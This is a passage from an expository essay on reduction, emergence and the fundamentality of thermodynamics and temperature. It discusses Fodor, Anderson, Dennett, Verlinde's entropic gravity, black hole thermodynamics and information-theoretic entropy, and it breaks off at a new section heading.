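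He also gives a case in which the detail matters. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two equally common carcinogens. To add invented numbers, suppose one gives a smoker a 10 per cent chance of lung cancer and the other 20 per cent. A general law about smoking would put the risk at 15 per cent, which is wrong for every individual smoker. The chemist's explanation, which identifies the carcinogen, is narrower but deeper. Sober considers both breadth and depth virtues in an explanation, and thinks the choice between them is a matter of taste.

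He seems right that the atoms explain why this peg gets stuck, but the choice of explanation is not always a matter of taste. If a carpenter asks why no rigid peg of this size and shape ever fits, a record of the atoms in one peg does not answer the question. A physicist could answer it in terms of atoms, but only by showing that the result is the same for every rigid arrangement with those dimensions, so the explanation would still depend on the dimensions. Similarly, the paths of all the molecules in a box explain the force on its walls at a given moment, but not why helium and xenon exert the same pressure at the same temperature and number of molecules per litre.

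### Laws about money

The peg example concerns a single object, but the American philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related argument about laws in *Special Sciences* (1974). A special science is any science other than basic physics. The paper's subtitle, "The Disunity of Science as a Working Hypothesis", reverses the title of Oppenheim and Putnam's paper.

Fodor starts from Nagel's requirement that bridge laws link the terms of the higher-level science to those of physics. He adds that the physical term must name a kind, by which he means roughly a property that appears in laws. Many properties do not appear in laws; for example, many objects have travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no law of nature applies to them for that reason.

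Fodor's main example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value, people spend the one with less silver and keep the other. The law is about monetary exchanges, and people can pay with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills or by signing a cheque. Philosophers call this multiple realization, meaning that different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level property. A physicist could describe each payment, but a description that covered all of them would be a long list of alternatives joined by "or". To count as a law, that description would also have to cover every form of money that people could have used but never did. Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if monetary exchanges matched a physical kind.

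He accepted that every payment is a physical event, a claim he called token physicalism ("token" means an individual instance). But he argued that reduction does not follow from this, because each payment can be physical even if payments as a group are not a physical kind. On this account, economists would still have a subject even if particles were large enough to watch, because physics has no terms to express some of the regularities in the world.

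The argument also explains why the laws of the special sciences have exceptions. Fodor assumed that the laws of basic physics have none. If exact bridge laws connected the special sciences' laws to those of physics, the higher-level laws could have no exceptions either. But if a higher-level kind corresponds to several alternative physical kinds, one of them may fail to produce the usual result, and physicists can find out why. Fodor therefore still regarded physics as the basic science, where other scientists look for explanations of the exceptions to their own laws.

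Sober asks why an explanation should fail because it contains the word "or". Suppose an economist had the complete list of physical forms of payment, and a physical law for each one. The economist could then deduce Gresham's law, and it is hard to see what would remain unexplained. Some ordinary laws are also lists in a sense. The law that water at normal pressure boils above 100 °C covers 101 °C, 102 °C and so on. A defender of Fodor can answer that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, while cheques and shell beads have little in common physically. Sober accepts the difference but does not think it shows that laws cannot contain "or". Fodor admitted that his rule against such laws was optional, but he kept it because without it he had no account of what a kind is.

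Other critics argue that the items on such a list may have something in common after all. If all examples of memory are alike, for instance, they may share a physical property that nobody has identified. Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis raised this objection as early as 1972, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, found Kim's later criticisms persuasive but held that much of the case against reduction survives them.

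It is also unclear how much independence the argument is meant to establish. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, observes that Fodor wavers between a claim about knowledge and a claim about the world. The first would be that people could not discover or state the laws of economics by doing physics, and the second that those laws hold independently of the laws of physics. The example of money supports the first claim much better than the second.

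Temperature fits the argument less well than money does. Gases, magnets and light have temperatures for different microscopic reasons, but the definition 1/T = ∂S/∂E captures in physical terms what these cases have in common, so physicists do not need to define temperature by listing them.

### Rebuilding the world from its laws

The solid-state physicist Philip Anderson defended the autonomy of higher levels in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, including human brains, but objected to the idea that only the people who study those laws are doing fundamental research. He argued that scientists may be able to reduce everything to simple laws without being able to reconstruct the universe from them. He called the belief that such reconstruction is possible the "constructionist" hypothesis, and thought that it fails for large and complex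 systems.

His first example is ammonia, a molecule shaped like a pyramid, with three hydrogen atoms at the base and a nitrogen atom at the top. The laws governing the molecule do not favour either side of the base. In quantum mechanics, any state of the molecule that does not change with time must therefore be an equal mixture of the pyramid and the same pyramid turned inside out. An ammonia molecule that starts as a pyramid turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, as the nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens.

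A stationary ammonia molecule is correctly described as an equal mixture of two opposite arrangements, but larger systems can stay in one. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, keeps its left-handed or right-handed shape. Some crystals have a positive and a negative end. The laws of physics equally allow the reverse arrangement, but a large crystal would not switch to it in anything like the age of the universe. Physicists call it broken symmetry when the laws treat two states alike but the system stays in one of them. The equal mixture is useless for describing such a crystal, so physicists need new concepts, such as rigidity.

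Anderson also pointed out that such concepts can take a long time to find. In superconductivity, some cold metals conduct electricity without any resistance. Physicists knew every basic law needed to explain this about 30 years before anyone succeeded.

A reductionist can use the same history. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity in 1957 using the quantum mechanics of electrons in a metal. The long delay shows that they needed an original idea, but not that superconductivity depends on anything besides electrons and the atoms around them. Much of the disagreement between Anderson and Weinberg is about the word "fundamental". Weinberg applied it to laws that explain other laws, while Anderson applied it to research that requires new concepts and as much creativity as particle physics, so both can be right. Anderson has a good argument against anyone who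 expects to learn chemistry by studying electrons one at a time.

### Behaviour that does not depend on the details

Robert Laughlin and David Pines made a bolder claim in *The Theory of Everything* (2000). They noted that the known equation for the quantum mechanics of electrons and atomic nuclei covers nearly everything on the human scale, from air to people. But each added particle multiplies the memory needed to store a full solution. If one particle takes 1,000 numbers, ten take 10³⁰. Laughlin and Pines concluded that no computer would ever solve the equation accurately for more than about ten particles. This was too pessimistic, because physicists and chemists now calculate accurate energies for much larger molecules with methods that never store the full solution.

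Laughlin and Pines's main argument is about behaviour that would be the same under many different microscopic laws, and it does not depend on what computers can calculate. Sound waves travel through every crystal, whatever its atoms are, because a crystal is rigid and springs back when something disturbs it. Someone who measures the sound therefore learns little about the atoms. Laughlin and Pines use the term "protectorate" for a stable state of matter whose low-energy behaviour depends only on a general principle of this kind.

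Superconductors are another example. Experimenters use them to measure a combination of natural constants with great accuracy. Laughlin and Pines argue that nobody could deduce such an exact result from the microscopic equation, because the equation can only be solved approximately for a large system. They add that the result would still be exact if the equation were different.

The first part of this argument is too strong. Physicists can sometimes derive an exact result without solving the equations of motion, by showing that it holds for every solution. For example, they can prove that energy is conserved from the fact that the laws of motion do not change with time, without calculating the path of a single molecule. Also, only some features of a system are insensitive to detail. Helium and xenon obey the same gas law, but at the same temperature sound travels nearly six times as fast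 in helium because its atoms are lighter.

Both sides appeal to the gas law's insensitivity to molecular detail. Many different laws of motion would produce the gas law, which helps Weinberg's followers argue that explanation runs only upwards from mechanics. Laughlin and Pines could infer from the same fact that the particular laws molecules obey are not the reason the gas law holds. These conclusions are compatible, since the laws of molecules can be sufficient for the gas law without being necessary for it. Physicists can often use a method called renormalization to calculate which details stop mattering at larger scales. Because the calculation can start from a microscopic model, a reductionist can argue that the lower level explains the insensitivity itself.

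### Patterns and shorter descriptions

Defenders of autonomy often say that higher-level sciences capture patterns that physics misses. Sober notes that this is a claim about describing things, not explaining them. The claim also needs some limit on what counts as a pattern. For example, saying that each is either a pineapple or a prime number doesn't answer the question of what pineapples and prime numbers have in common.

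In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defined a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has found that description. He used a computer program to print frames of 900 dots, arranged in black and white bars, and added more random noise to some frames than to others. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a frame is nearly clean, the sender can save most of these bits by stating the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions. Nine wrong dots, for instance, would take about ten bits each to locate, or 90 in all. The noisiest frame has so many exceptions that the rule saves nothing.

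Two people can find different patterns in the same series of dots. One may use a simple rule that often fails, and the other a complicated rule that fails 5 per cent of the time. Both can make money betting on the next dot. Dennett thinks there may be no way to say that one is right and the other wrong, because the first has traded accuracy for speed.

He also considers the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and every other cell turns off. This rule determines everything that happens, and no cell ever moves. Yet certain groups of five cells, called gliders, seem to travel diagonally across the grid, and other shapes called eaters can destroy them. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders can quickly predict what will happen, though stray cells may spoil the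 prediction. In principle, a person could build a chess-playing computer out of such shapes. An observer who knew what it was could then predict its next move by thinking about chess instead of updating trillions of cells.

Dennett was mainly interested in whether beliefs are real, but his test also applies to a gas. A mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and a full microstate takes six numbers for each molecule, three for position and three for velocity. The macrostate takes only three numbers in total, such as the amount of gas, its volume and its temperature. An engineer can use these to calculate the pressure and to predict that it will double if the gas is squeezed into half the volume at the same temperature.

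But nobody could recover the positions of the molecules from the three numbers, so they are not a shorter description of the same data. Entropy measures how much they leave out. For a mole of helium at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the missing information is about 22 bits per atom, or roughly 10²⁵ bits in total. In terms of the dot frames, a gas is nearly all noise. Dennett accepts that people may ignore noise they do not care about. Temperature passes this looser form of his test, because the three numbers are enough to predict pressure and the flow of heat extremely well while leaving out almost everything else.

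The length of a description depends on the language it is in, but this matters little for large amounts of data. Dennett took his measure from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who used the length of the shortest computer program that generates the data. Changing the programming language changes that length by no more than a fixed amount. Manolo Martínez and a co-author have since based a simpler criterion for real patterns on a related measure.

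Reductionists have little reason to reject Dennett's test. Yudkowsky made much the same point about the wings of a 747. In the Game of Life, the rule for single cells produces every glider and also the stray cells that break gliders up. The test gives a good reason to call temperature real, but it does not show that the laws of temperature are independent of the laws of molecules.

### Grading levels by stability

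*From Grounding to Stabilisation* (Sendall, 2026) ranks scientific models by how wide a range of changes leaves their constant quantities the same, within a stated margin of error. It uses this measure because a pattern that can be described briefly may still disappear a moment later. The proposal is written C → P(I), where C stands for the conditions, P for the pattern that appears under them, and I for whatever stays the same. Under this proposal, the dispute between emergence and reduction becomes a question about how stable the links between levels are.

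For a gas, C could be that the gas is thin and has many molecules, P the gas law, and I the ratio PV/NT (where P is pressure), which equals Boltzmann's constant. The ratio stays the same if someone changes the shape of the box or replaces helium with xenon, but not if the gas gets cold enough to condense.

The number of molecules matters too, because the kinetic temperature of a small sample fluctuates. A margin of 1 per cent requires about 6,700 molecules, and a margin of one part in a million requires about 7 × 10¹¹. On this approach, thermodynamics is more autonomous for a balloon than for a tiny pore in a rock, with no sharp line between them.

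The grade depends on which changes and what margin a scientist chooses. Sendall wants scientists to declare these choices, which makes the result testable but does not make the choices correct. Stability also does not distinguish emergent quantities from simple sums. The total mass of a gas stays the same however its molecules are rearranged, but it is only the sum of their masses.

*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review of work in physics, biology and the social sciences, uses novelty as the test instead. By this test, the steady pressure of a gas is emergent because no single molecule has it, but the mass of the gas is not. Many physicists associate emergence with universality, in which systems with different parts behave alike, but McKenzie says nobody has established whether universality is necessary or sufficient for novelty. The review describes each level as having its own objects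 and concepts, which give rise to "semi-autonomous" disciplines. It avoids calling the levels a hierarchy because the word might suggest that some are more fundamental than others.

### Which senses of "fundamental" the view accepts

Defenders of autonomy generally grant that the lower level is fundamental to what exists. For example, Fodor thought that every payment is a physical event, and Anderson thought that crystals obey the same laws as single atoms.

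Sober shows that if the physical facts at one moment fix all the higher-level facts at that moment, as conceded above, then someone who knows all the physical facts cannot improve a prediction by adding higher-level ones. A person who knew the position and velocity of every molecule in a box, and everything about the walls, would learn nothing more about the gas's future from hearing that it is at 300 K. Physics is complete in this sense but thermodynamics is not, because someone who knew only the temperature could learn a great deal from hearing about the molecules.

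The view mainly denies that the lower level is always fundamental in the sense that higher-level laws can be derived from it. Fodor thought that most special sciences lack the bridge laws that a derivation needs. Anderson doubted that scientists could work upwards from the basic laws without concepts they had found at the higher level, and Laughlin and Pines held that some exact results have no such derivation. These objections are weakest for the temperature of a simple gas, because physicists have the derivation in that case.

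Defenders of autonomy disagree about whether the lower level is fundamental in scope. Fodor granted that it is, since he thought the laws of physics apply to every event without exception. Laughlin and Pines thought some higher-level principles would remain true even if the microscopic equation were different. If they are right, those principles are more fundamental in scope than the equation.

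## The view that thermodynamics is itself fundamental

Some physicists and philosophers go further than the defenders of autonomy and argue that thermodynamics is one of the most fundamental theories in science, as fundamental as quantum mechanics or even more so. Several of their arguments concern gravity and black holes, where physicists use thermodynamics despite knowing little about any underlying parts.

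### Why Einstein and Eddington trusted thermodynamics

The British astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote in 1928 that the second law holds "the supreme position among the laws of Nature". He thought a new theory might survive a conflict with the accepted equations of electromagnetism, or even with an experiment, since experimenters make mistakes, but had no hope if it conflicted with the second law. Albert Einstein wrote late in life that classical thermodynamics was the only universal theory he was convinced physicists would never overthrow, within the range where its basic concepts apply. *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously* (Callender, 2001) quotes both remarks and mentions similar praise from Maxwell, Planck and Poincaré, but argues that this respect has led physicists into error.

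Einstein distinguished between two kinds of theory. A constructive theory starts from a model of hidden parts and builds the observed behaviour from them, as kinetic theory builds the gas law from colliding molecules. A principle theory starts from general statements that experience strongly supports, such as that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and works out what must be true of any system. Thermodynamics is the standard example. Such a theory is hard to overturn. For example, Carnot's result about perfect engines survived the rejection of the caloric theory because later physicists could derive it from the second law without any model of heat.

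Einstein used the same method for special relativity. Around 1905, other physicists were making assumptions about the microscopic structure of the apparatus to explain why experiments failed to detect the earth's motion through space. Einstein instead started from two general principles and derived their consequences. In *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022), te Vrugt, Needham and Schmitz find it strange that most people call relativity fundamental but not thermodynamics, when the two theories are built in such a similar way.

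Eddington and Einstein praised the scope and security of thermodynamics, but they did not claim that molecules depend on heat or that anyone could derive mechanics from the second law. According to Bishop's *The Physics of Emergence*, Einstein thought that physicists could in principle deduce every natural process, including life, from the most general laws. Someone can therefore share Einstein's confidence in thermodynamics and still expect to derive it from something else.

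### A complete minimal basis

In their philosophical case, te Vrugt and colleagues call a theory fundamental if it belongs to a complete minimal basis. This is a set of theories that is complete if everything else can be reduced to it, and minimal if removing any member would make it incomplete. In classical physics, for example, Newton's laws would belong to the basis but Kepler's would not, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's to a good approximation. The definition allows such approximate derivations, and "everything" can mean everything in physics, in case psychology or economics cannot be reduced to physics.

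On this definition, thermodynamics belongs to the basis only if it does not follow from the other members. The main argument that it does not is multiple realization. A box of gas and the radiation around it can have the same temperature, although the radiation contains no molecules. Te Vrugt, Needham and Schmitz also argue that physicists who derive phase transitions or irreversible processes from mechanics rely on assumptions that mechanics does not justify. If these arguments are right, thermodynamics is as fundamental as quantum mechanics, but not more so, because the definition does not rank the members of the basis.

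The philosopher Wayne Myrvold objects that the concepts of heat and work depend on which features of a system someone can manipulate. An engineer can push a piston but cannot steer single molecules, and nothing in the laws of particles makes the piston special. Myrvold concludes that thermodynamics, at least when narrowly understood as a theory of heat and work, cannot be a fundamental physical theory. Te Vrugt and colleagues answer that their definition does not exclude theories about manipulation, and that thermodynamics also covers the tendency of isolated systems to approach equilibrium, which requires no manipulation. The first answer is correct but shows how much depends on the definition. The second is better, provided that the tendency towards equilibrium does not itself follow from mechanics.

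### Gravity as an effect of entropy

Two cases from the physics of gravity are meant to make the argument from multiple realization more striking. The first begins with a long chain molecule, whose links can turn freely, in warm water. Every shape of the chain has the same energy, but there are far more coiled shapes than stretched ones. If someone pulls the ends apart, random jostling tends to coil the chain up again, and the person feels a pull. Physicists call this an entropic force. The pull F over a small distance Δx satisfies

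FΔx = TΔS,

where ΔS is the change in entropy, so the chain pulls harder when the water is warmer.

Verlinde (2010), in *On the Origin of Gravity and the Laws of Newton*, argued that gravity is also an entropic force. He relied on the holographic principle, a conjecture that the information needed to describe a region of space fits on the surface around it. Imagine a sphere of radius R around a mass M. Its surface has area A = 4πR² and stores N bits of information, with

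N = Ac³/(Għ),

where c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At this stage G is only a constant that fixes how many bits fit on a given area.

The mass has energy E = Mc². Verlinde assumed that this energy is spread evenly over the bits, so that each has ½kT, as a gas molecule has for each direction of its motion. Then Mc² = ½NkT, and putting in the value of N gives the temperature of the surface:

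T = GħM/(2πkcR²).

Now let a particle of mass m move towards the surface by a distance Δx. Verlinde postulated that the entropy of the surface rises by

ΔS = 2πk(mc/ħ)Δx.

He took the idea from Jacob Bekenstein's argument that a particle very close to a black hole already counts as part of it. Multiplying the temperature by the entropy change and dividing by Δx gives

F = GMm/R²,

which is Newton's law of gravity, with G as Newton's constant.

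For a sphere the size of the earth, the formulas give about 2 × 10⁸⁴ bits at a temperature of 4 × 10⁻²⁰ K. Lowering a kilogram by one metre raises the entropy by about 1.8 × 10⁴³k. Multiplying this entropy increase by the temperature gives 9.8 joules, the work that gravity does on a kilogram that descends a metre.

Entropic gravity is speculative. According to the review *Entropy applications in cosmology* (2026), Verlinde's derivation assumes that space is not fundamental and that surfaces store the microscopic information. Verlinde chose the factor 2π in the entropy formula so that it would also yield Newton's law of motion, F = ma. He conceded that the derivation "had to work", partly because physicists had used Newton's laws to arrive at the black-hole physics he started from. *Comments on Verlinde's entropic gravity* (2010) says it is unclear which information is hidden when the particle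 approaches the surface, and questions the use of the relativistic energy Mc² to obtain a non-relativistic force.

Verlinde later extended the theory to explain why stars in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the visible matter can account for. Most astronomers attribute the extra speed to unseen dark matter. *Emergence of Spacetime* (2020) reports that the theory fits a large set of galaxies but not dwarf galaxies. This failure makes the theory a weak basis for a claim about what is fundamental in nature.

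Te Vrugt, Needham and Schmitz accept that Verlinde's theory may be false and ask what would follow if it were true. Verlinde leaves open which rules govern the bits, and many different sets of rules would give the surface the same thermodynamics, and so the same gravity. They infer that gravity reduces to thermodynamics but not to the particular rules of our universe, even though the thermodynamics comes from those rules, which makes them seem the most fundamental at first. Similarly, pain may not reduce to the human nervous system if reptiles feel it too.

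The alternative rules are only hypothetical, but defenders of this view do not think this matters. Suppose a catastrophe killed every animal except humans. If pain could not be reduced to human biology before, the deaths of the other animals would hardly make it reducible.

This is a good reply about pain, but it does not show that thermodynamics belongs in a minimal basis. If physicists discovered the actual rules and derived the thermodynamics of the bits from them, they could derive gravity too, and adding thermodynamics to the basis would make it larger than necessary. A universe with different rules could also have gravity, but that does not show that our rules fail to produce it here.

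### The laws of black holes

A black hole is a region that light cannot leave, and its boundary is the event horizon. In the early 1970s physicists found four laws of black holes that closely match the laws of thermodynamics. Curiel (2014), in *Classical Black Holes Are Hot*, lists the two sets of laws side by side. In the black hole laws, the surface gravity κ takes the place of temperature and the horizon's area A takes the place of entropy. Surface gravity is the force per unit mass that someone far away would have to exert, through a rope, to hold an object still just above the horizon.

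| Law | Ordinary bodies | Black holes |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroth | T is the same throughout a body in equilibrium | κ is the same all over the horizon of an unchanging black hole |
| First | dE = T dS − P dV + Ω dJ | dM = (κ/8π) dA + Ω dJ |
| Second | The entropy of an isolated system never decreases | The area of the horizon never decreases |
| Third | No process can bring T to zero | No process can bring κ to zero |

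Here E is energy, M is the black hole's mass, Ω is the rate of rotation and J is the angular momentum, in units where mass and energy are the same quantity.

The second law of black hole mechanics limits the energy that merging black holes can release, much as the second law of thermodynamics limits the work an engine can extract from hot steam. The horizon area of a black hole that does not rotate is proportional to the square of its mass. If two such holes of 30 solar masses each merge, the area of the new horizon must be at least the sum of the old ones, so the new hole must have at least √(30² + 30²), or about 42, solar masses. At most about 18 solar masses can escape as gravitational waves.

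At first, most physicists thought the likeness between the laws of black hole mechanics and the laws of thermodynamics was only formal. They expected a black hole to absorb radiation and emit none, so its temperature would have to be absolute zero whatever its surface gravity. Stephen Hawking changed their minds in 1974 by calculating that, because of quantum effects, a black hole emits radiation like a warm body at a temperature proportional to its surface gravity. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, that temperature is about 60 billionths of a kelvin.

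Curiel argues that black holes have a temperature even without quantum theory. A black hole that absorbs radiation gives off gravitational waves, so it is not a perfect absorber of energy in every form. He also points out that physicists need quantum theory to explain how warm bodies radiate. Using that radiation to define temperature, and then concluding that only quantum theory can give a black hole a temperature, therefore assumes the conclusion.

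His positive argument is a heat engine that uses a black hole as its cold end:

1. Far from the hole, a small insulated box takes in hot fluid from a large supply at temperature T₀, and the fluid pushes back a piston.
2. Someone slowly lowers the box towards the hole on a rope, and its weight does work on the way down, like the weight in a clock.
3. At a chosen distance the box stops, and the fluid expands further and cools.
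4. The piston pushes the fluid into the hole.
5. The empty box, which has almost no weight, goes back up at almost no cost.

Curiel chooses the final temperature of the fluid to keep the total entropy of the fluid and the hole constant. The share of the heat that turns into work is then 1 − T_BH/T₀, where T_BH is the hole's surface gravity multiplied by a universal constant. A perfect engine between ordinary bodies obeys the same formula. For example, one that runs between 600 K and 300 K turns half its heat into work. Since Kelvin defined absolute temperature using such engines, Curiel concludes that surface gravity is a real temperature.

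The calculation assumes that the black hole has a temperature and an entropy, and that its entropy adds to that of the fluid. It therefore shows which quantity would be the black hole's temperature if it has one. Curiel also concedes that a non-rotating black hole keeps growing as the engine runs, so the cycle is not fully reversible, and he cannot use it to prove that all reversible engines of this kind are equally efficient.

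Dougherty and Callender (2016), in *Black Hole Thermodynamics*, reply that the likeness may be no more than formal. They compare it to the work of the economist Irving Fisher, a student of the thermodynamicist Willard Gibbs, who tried to model economics on thermodynamics in 1892. Some equations matched, but most economists eventually lost interest. Dougherty and Callender point to several places where black holes do not behave like warm bodies:

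- The real zeroth law is about bodies being in equilibrium with one another, which is what makes thermometers possible. Nothing in the black-hole version corresponds to one hole being in equilibrium with another.
- Two litres of warm water have the same temperature as one. If a black hole without rotation doubles in mass, its surface gravity halves.
- Two bodies at the same temperature do not gain entropy merely by touching, but two equal black holes that merge gain area.

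Dougherty and Callender also question the original reason for assigning entropy to black holes. Bekenstein worried that hot matter takes its entropy out of the universe when it falls into a black hole, which would break the second law unless the hole gained entropy. They answer that a steam engine that falls past the horizon is as efficient as before, and that an observer who fell in with it could confirm this.

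The philosopher David Wallace defends the opposite view in *The case for black hole thermodynamics* (2017). Hawking radiation is central to his argument because it allows black holes to be in thermal contact with one another. That answers the objection about equilibrium, but only for black holes that obey quantum theory. This is a problem for te Vrugt and colleagues, whose argument needs a black hole without quantum effects. Such a black hole has no parts and no microstates, so its temperature could not come from statistics. They acknowledge that their argument depends on Curiel's being right. The case for a quantum black hole having a temperature is much stronger, but it may well have microstates. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa counted the microstates of a limited class of black holes in string theory, a proposed quantum theory of gravity, and their result matched the entropy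 given by the area.

Te Vrugt, Needham and Schmitz could answer that black holes would obey thermodynamics even if they had no microstates. But the main evidence that black holes obey the four laws is that physicists can derive them from the geometry of general relativity and a few assumptions about matter, although the third law still lacks a generally accepted proof. If Curiel is right, temperature is more varied than previously thought, and thermodynamics covers at least one kind of object that statistical mechanics does not. General relativity would still be the more fundamental theory of black holes, however, in the sense that the laws can be derived from it.

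### Laws about what is possible

The physicist David Deutsch holds that the second law is emergent, that physicists cannot derive it from microscopic laws, and that microscopic laws are not always more fundamental. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) calls deriving the second law from microscopic laws notoriously problematic, but notes that physicists have made much progress on a statistical version in quantum theory.

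Deutsch and Chiara Marletto have developed constructor theory, in which the basic laws specify which tasks are possible. A task is a change from one kind of state to another. It is possible if the laws of physics set no limit, short of perfection, on how well a device could carry it out and remain able to do so again. Marletto applied this idea to heat in *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016).

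She started from an older formulation by the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory, which Elliott Lieb and Jakob Yngvason later refined. It concerns which states a body can reach from which others if the only other effect is to raise or lower a weight. A falling weight can turn a paddle and warm a tank of water, but no machine can cool the water and lift the weight with no other effect. In this form, the second law is that some changes are possible while their reverses are not.

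The older formulation takes weights and ordinary machinery for granted, so it applies only to large bodies, and nobody can say exactly how large. Marletto replaced the weight with any system that meets certain conditions, stated entirely in terms of possible and impossible tasks. *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025) notes that this removes the ambiguity about what counts as a store of work. The resulting laws apply at every scale and under many different laws of motion. The second law also becomes exact. In the statistical account, it is only extremely improbable that the water will cool and lift the weight. Marletto's version allows this to happen by chance but rules out any device that could produce it reliably.

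If this programme succeeds, the second law will constrain any future theory of particles, as Einstein's principles constrain theories of space and time. This is the best argument that the second law is fundamental, because it does not depend on entropic gravity or black holes. It gives less support to the idea that temperature is fundamental, because Marletto's formulation does not start from temperature, equilibrium or coarse-graining, on the grounds that they are approximations. The second law could therefore be fundamental even if temperature is not.

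### Conditions that mechanics leaves out

A more modest argument concerns what a physicist must add to mechanics before temperature appears. The chemist and physicist Hans Primas argued that new properties often emerge when someone restricts a fundamental theory to a narrower range of situations, and that there are as many possible restrictions as contexts of investigation. In an example Bishop takes from Anderson, the sugar molecules in living things all have the same handedness, but chemists who make sugar in thermal equilibrium get equal numbers of left- and right-handed molecules. The laws of atoms are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the context in which the molecules formed.

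Bishop and the physicist Harald Atmanspacher call this contextual emergence. In their view, the lower-level description supplies some of the necessary conditions for a higher-level property, but not enough to produce it. For temperature, the missing condition is thermal equilibrium. A list of molecules' positions and velocities does not include equilibrium as a property, and without equilibrium the molecules' average energy may not be a temperature at all. For example, the molecules in a jet of very cold gas have a great deal of kinetic energy from moving together in the same direction.

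A reductionist can reply that equilibrium is also a fact about molecules. In principle, someone who knew the microstate and the laws of motion could calculate whether the pressure and other large-scale quantities will stay steady. That person would still have to choose which quantities to follow, how closely and for how long, and mechanics does not determine those choices. Bishop notes that "obeying" the laws of particles can mean that those laws govern everything above them or only that they constrain it. Contextual emergence needs the second, weaker meaning. The temperature of a gas does not show which meaning is correct, because the context can itself consist of particles, such as those in the walls of the box.

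### Taking thermodynamics too seriously

Callender draws a different lesson from the same facts about equilibrium, using an example from the physicist Shang-keng Ma. Someone pours boiling water into a teacup. For a few seconds the temperature and volume hardly change, so the water is in equilibrium on that timescale. Over the next hour it cools to room temperature and is then in equilibrium on a timescale of a few hours. In two or three days much of it evaporates. Even the cup slowly loses molecules over the years. Equilibrium is therefore approximate and depends on how long someone watches, but many statistical mechanics textbooks define it as a probability distribution that never changes. Callender objects that no real cup of water could match this definition, since every cup was out of equilibrium at some time.

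Callender thinks physicists make the same mistake with the second law. They often take it to mean that the entropy of an isolated system rises steadily, and then look for a molecular quantity that always does so. A single isolated gas that obeys classical mechanics can have no such quantity, because the gas will eventually return almost exactly to its earlier state. Some physicists therefore define entropy for an imaginary collection of gases. Callender objects that this keeps the wording of the law but no longer explains why this particular gas, or this cup of coffee, behaves as it does, which was the original question.

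Callender's remedy, like Schaffner's, is to require only that the molecular theory provide an approximate counterpart of the second law. The theory need not reproduce the law exactly, just as red paint need not consist of red particles. For example, physicists might show that the entropy of a system in equilibrium does not fall over very long periods of observation, given that the early universe was very far from equilibrium.

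Te Vrugt and colleagues reply that if "reduction" is defined loosely enough to fit this case, it no longer shows that the reducing theory is more fundamental. Their worry is reasonable, because almost any two theories are alike in some respects. But the molecular theory does more than resemble thermodynamics. It predicts the errors of thermodynamics, such as those for a sample of a hundred molecules, while thermodynamics offers no similar account of what molecules do.

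Thermodynamics has a strong claim to be more general. Quantum field theory and general relativity contradict each other, so at least one of them must fail somewhere, while physicists use thermodynamics successfully alongside both and have measured heat flowing between single atomic nuclei. But a claim can be general and secure because it depends on so little. No discovery in biology will change the fact that at least two people in any group of 367 share a birthday, but that does not make this fact more fundamental than biology. If counting microstates is enough to explain the second law, then the law is secure for a similar reason, and Eddington and Einstein were right to trust it even though it is not a basic law of nature. If the explanation also requires an assumption that mechanics cannot supply, that assumption belongs in the fundamental description, and te Vrugt, Needham and Schmitz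 have a case for calling it thermodynamics.

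## The view that temperature depends on what the observer knows

If mechanics alone does not fully explain heat, the explanation may also need an observer. Some physicists and writers hold that the entropy of a gas measures how much an observer does not know about its molecules. Since temperature depends on how entropy changes with energy, they conclude that temperature also depends partly on the observer. In the bolder version of this view, it depends on what the observer knows, and in the more careful version, on what the observer can measure and control.

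### From probability to temperature

The bolder argument is that temperature is in the mind, because it is defined in terms of probabilities. Probability describes knowledge, because each molecule has a definite position whatever probability anyone assigns to it. Entropy is a function of these probabilities, and temperature is defined by the derivative of entropy with respect to energy.

The link between entropy and probability comes from information theory. In 1948 Claude Shannon, an American mathematician and engineer, proposed to measure uncertainty about the state of a system by

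H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of state i. If W states are equally likely, H equals ln W, and multiplying by Boltzmann's constant gives the statistical entropy, k ln W. For someone who knows only that a box holds four molecules, all sixteen left-right arrangements are equally likely and the entropy is k ln 16. Someone who has counted two molecules in each half has only six arrangements left to consider, and an entropy of k ln 6. Someone who has located all four has an entropy of zero.

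The American physicist Edwin Jaynes rebuilt statistical mechanics on this idea, and others still develop it. For example, *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) treats entropy as a measure of ignorance rather than disorder, and relates information to the work available when gases mix.

The claim that probability describes knowledge is controversial, since many statisticians use probabilities only for how often things happen. But the argument has difficulties even for people who accept that claim. Jaynes (1965), in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, compared the entropy calculated from probabilities with the entropy that experimenters obtain from heat measurements. Many ways of assigning probabilities to the microstates of a gas give the correct average energy. Jaynes proved that only the most spread-out of them gives the measured entropy, and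 that the others give less. Someone who knows only the large-scale quantities will therefore calculate the measured entropy, while someone who also knows extra facts about the molecules will calculate a lower one, even though the heat measurements are the same.

The step from entropy to temperature is weaker still, because temperature depends only on how entropy changes with energy. Physicists can choose the size of the cells they use to count microstates. A physicist whose cells are a thousand times smaller than a colleague's will count a thousand times as many microstates and calculate an entropy that is k ln 1000 higher. This difference is the same at every energy, so both calculate the same temperature.

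### Water whose every molecule is known

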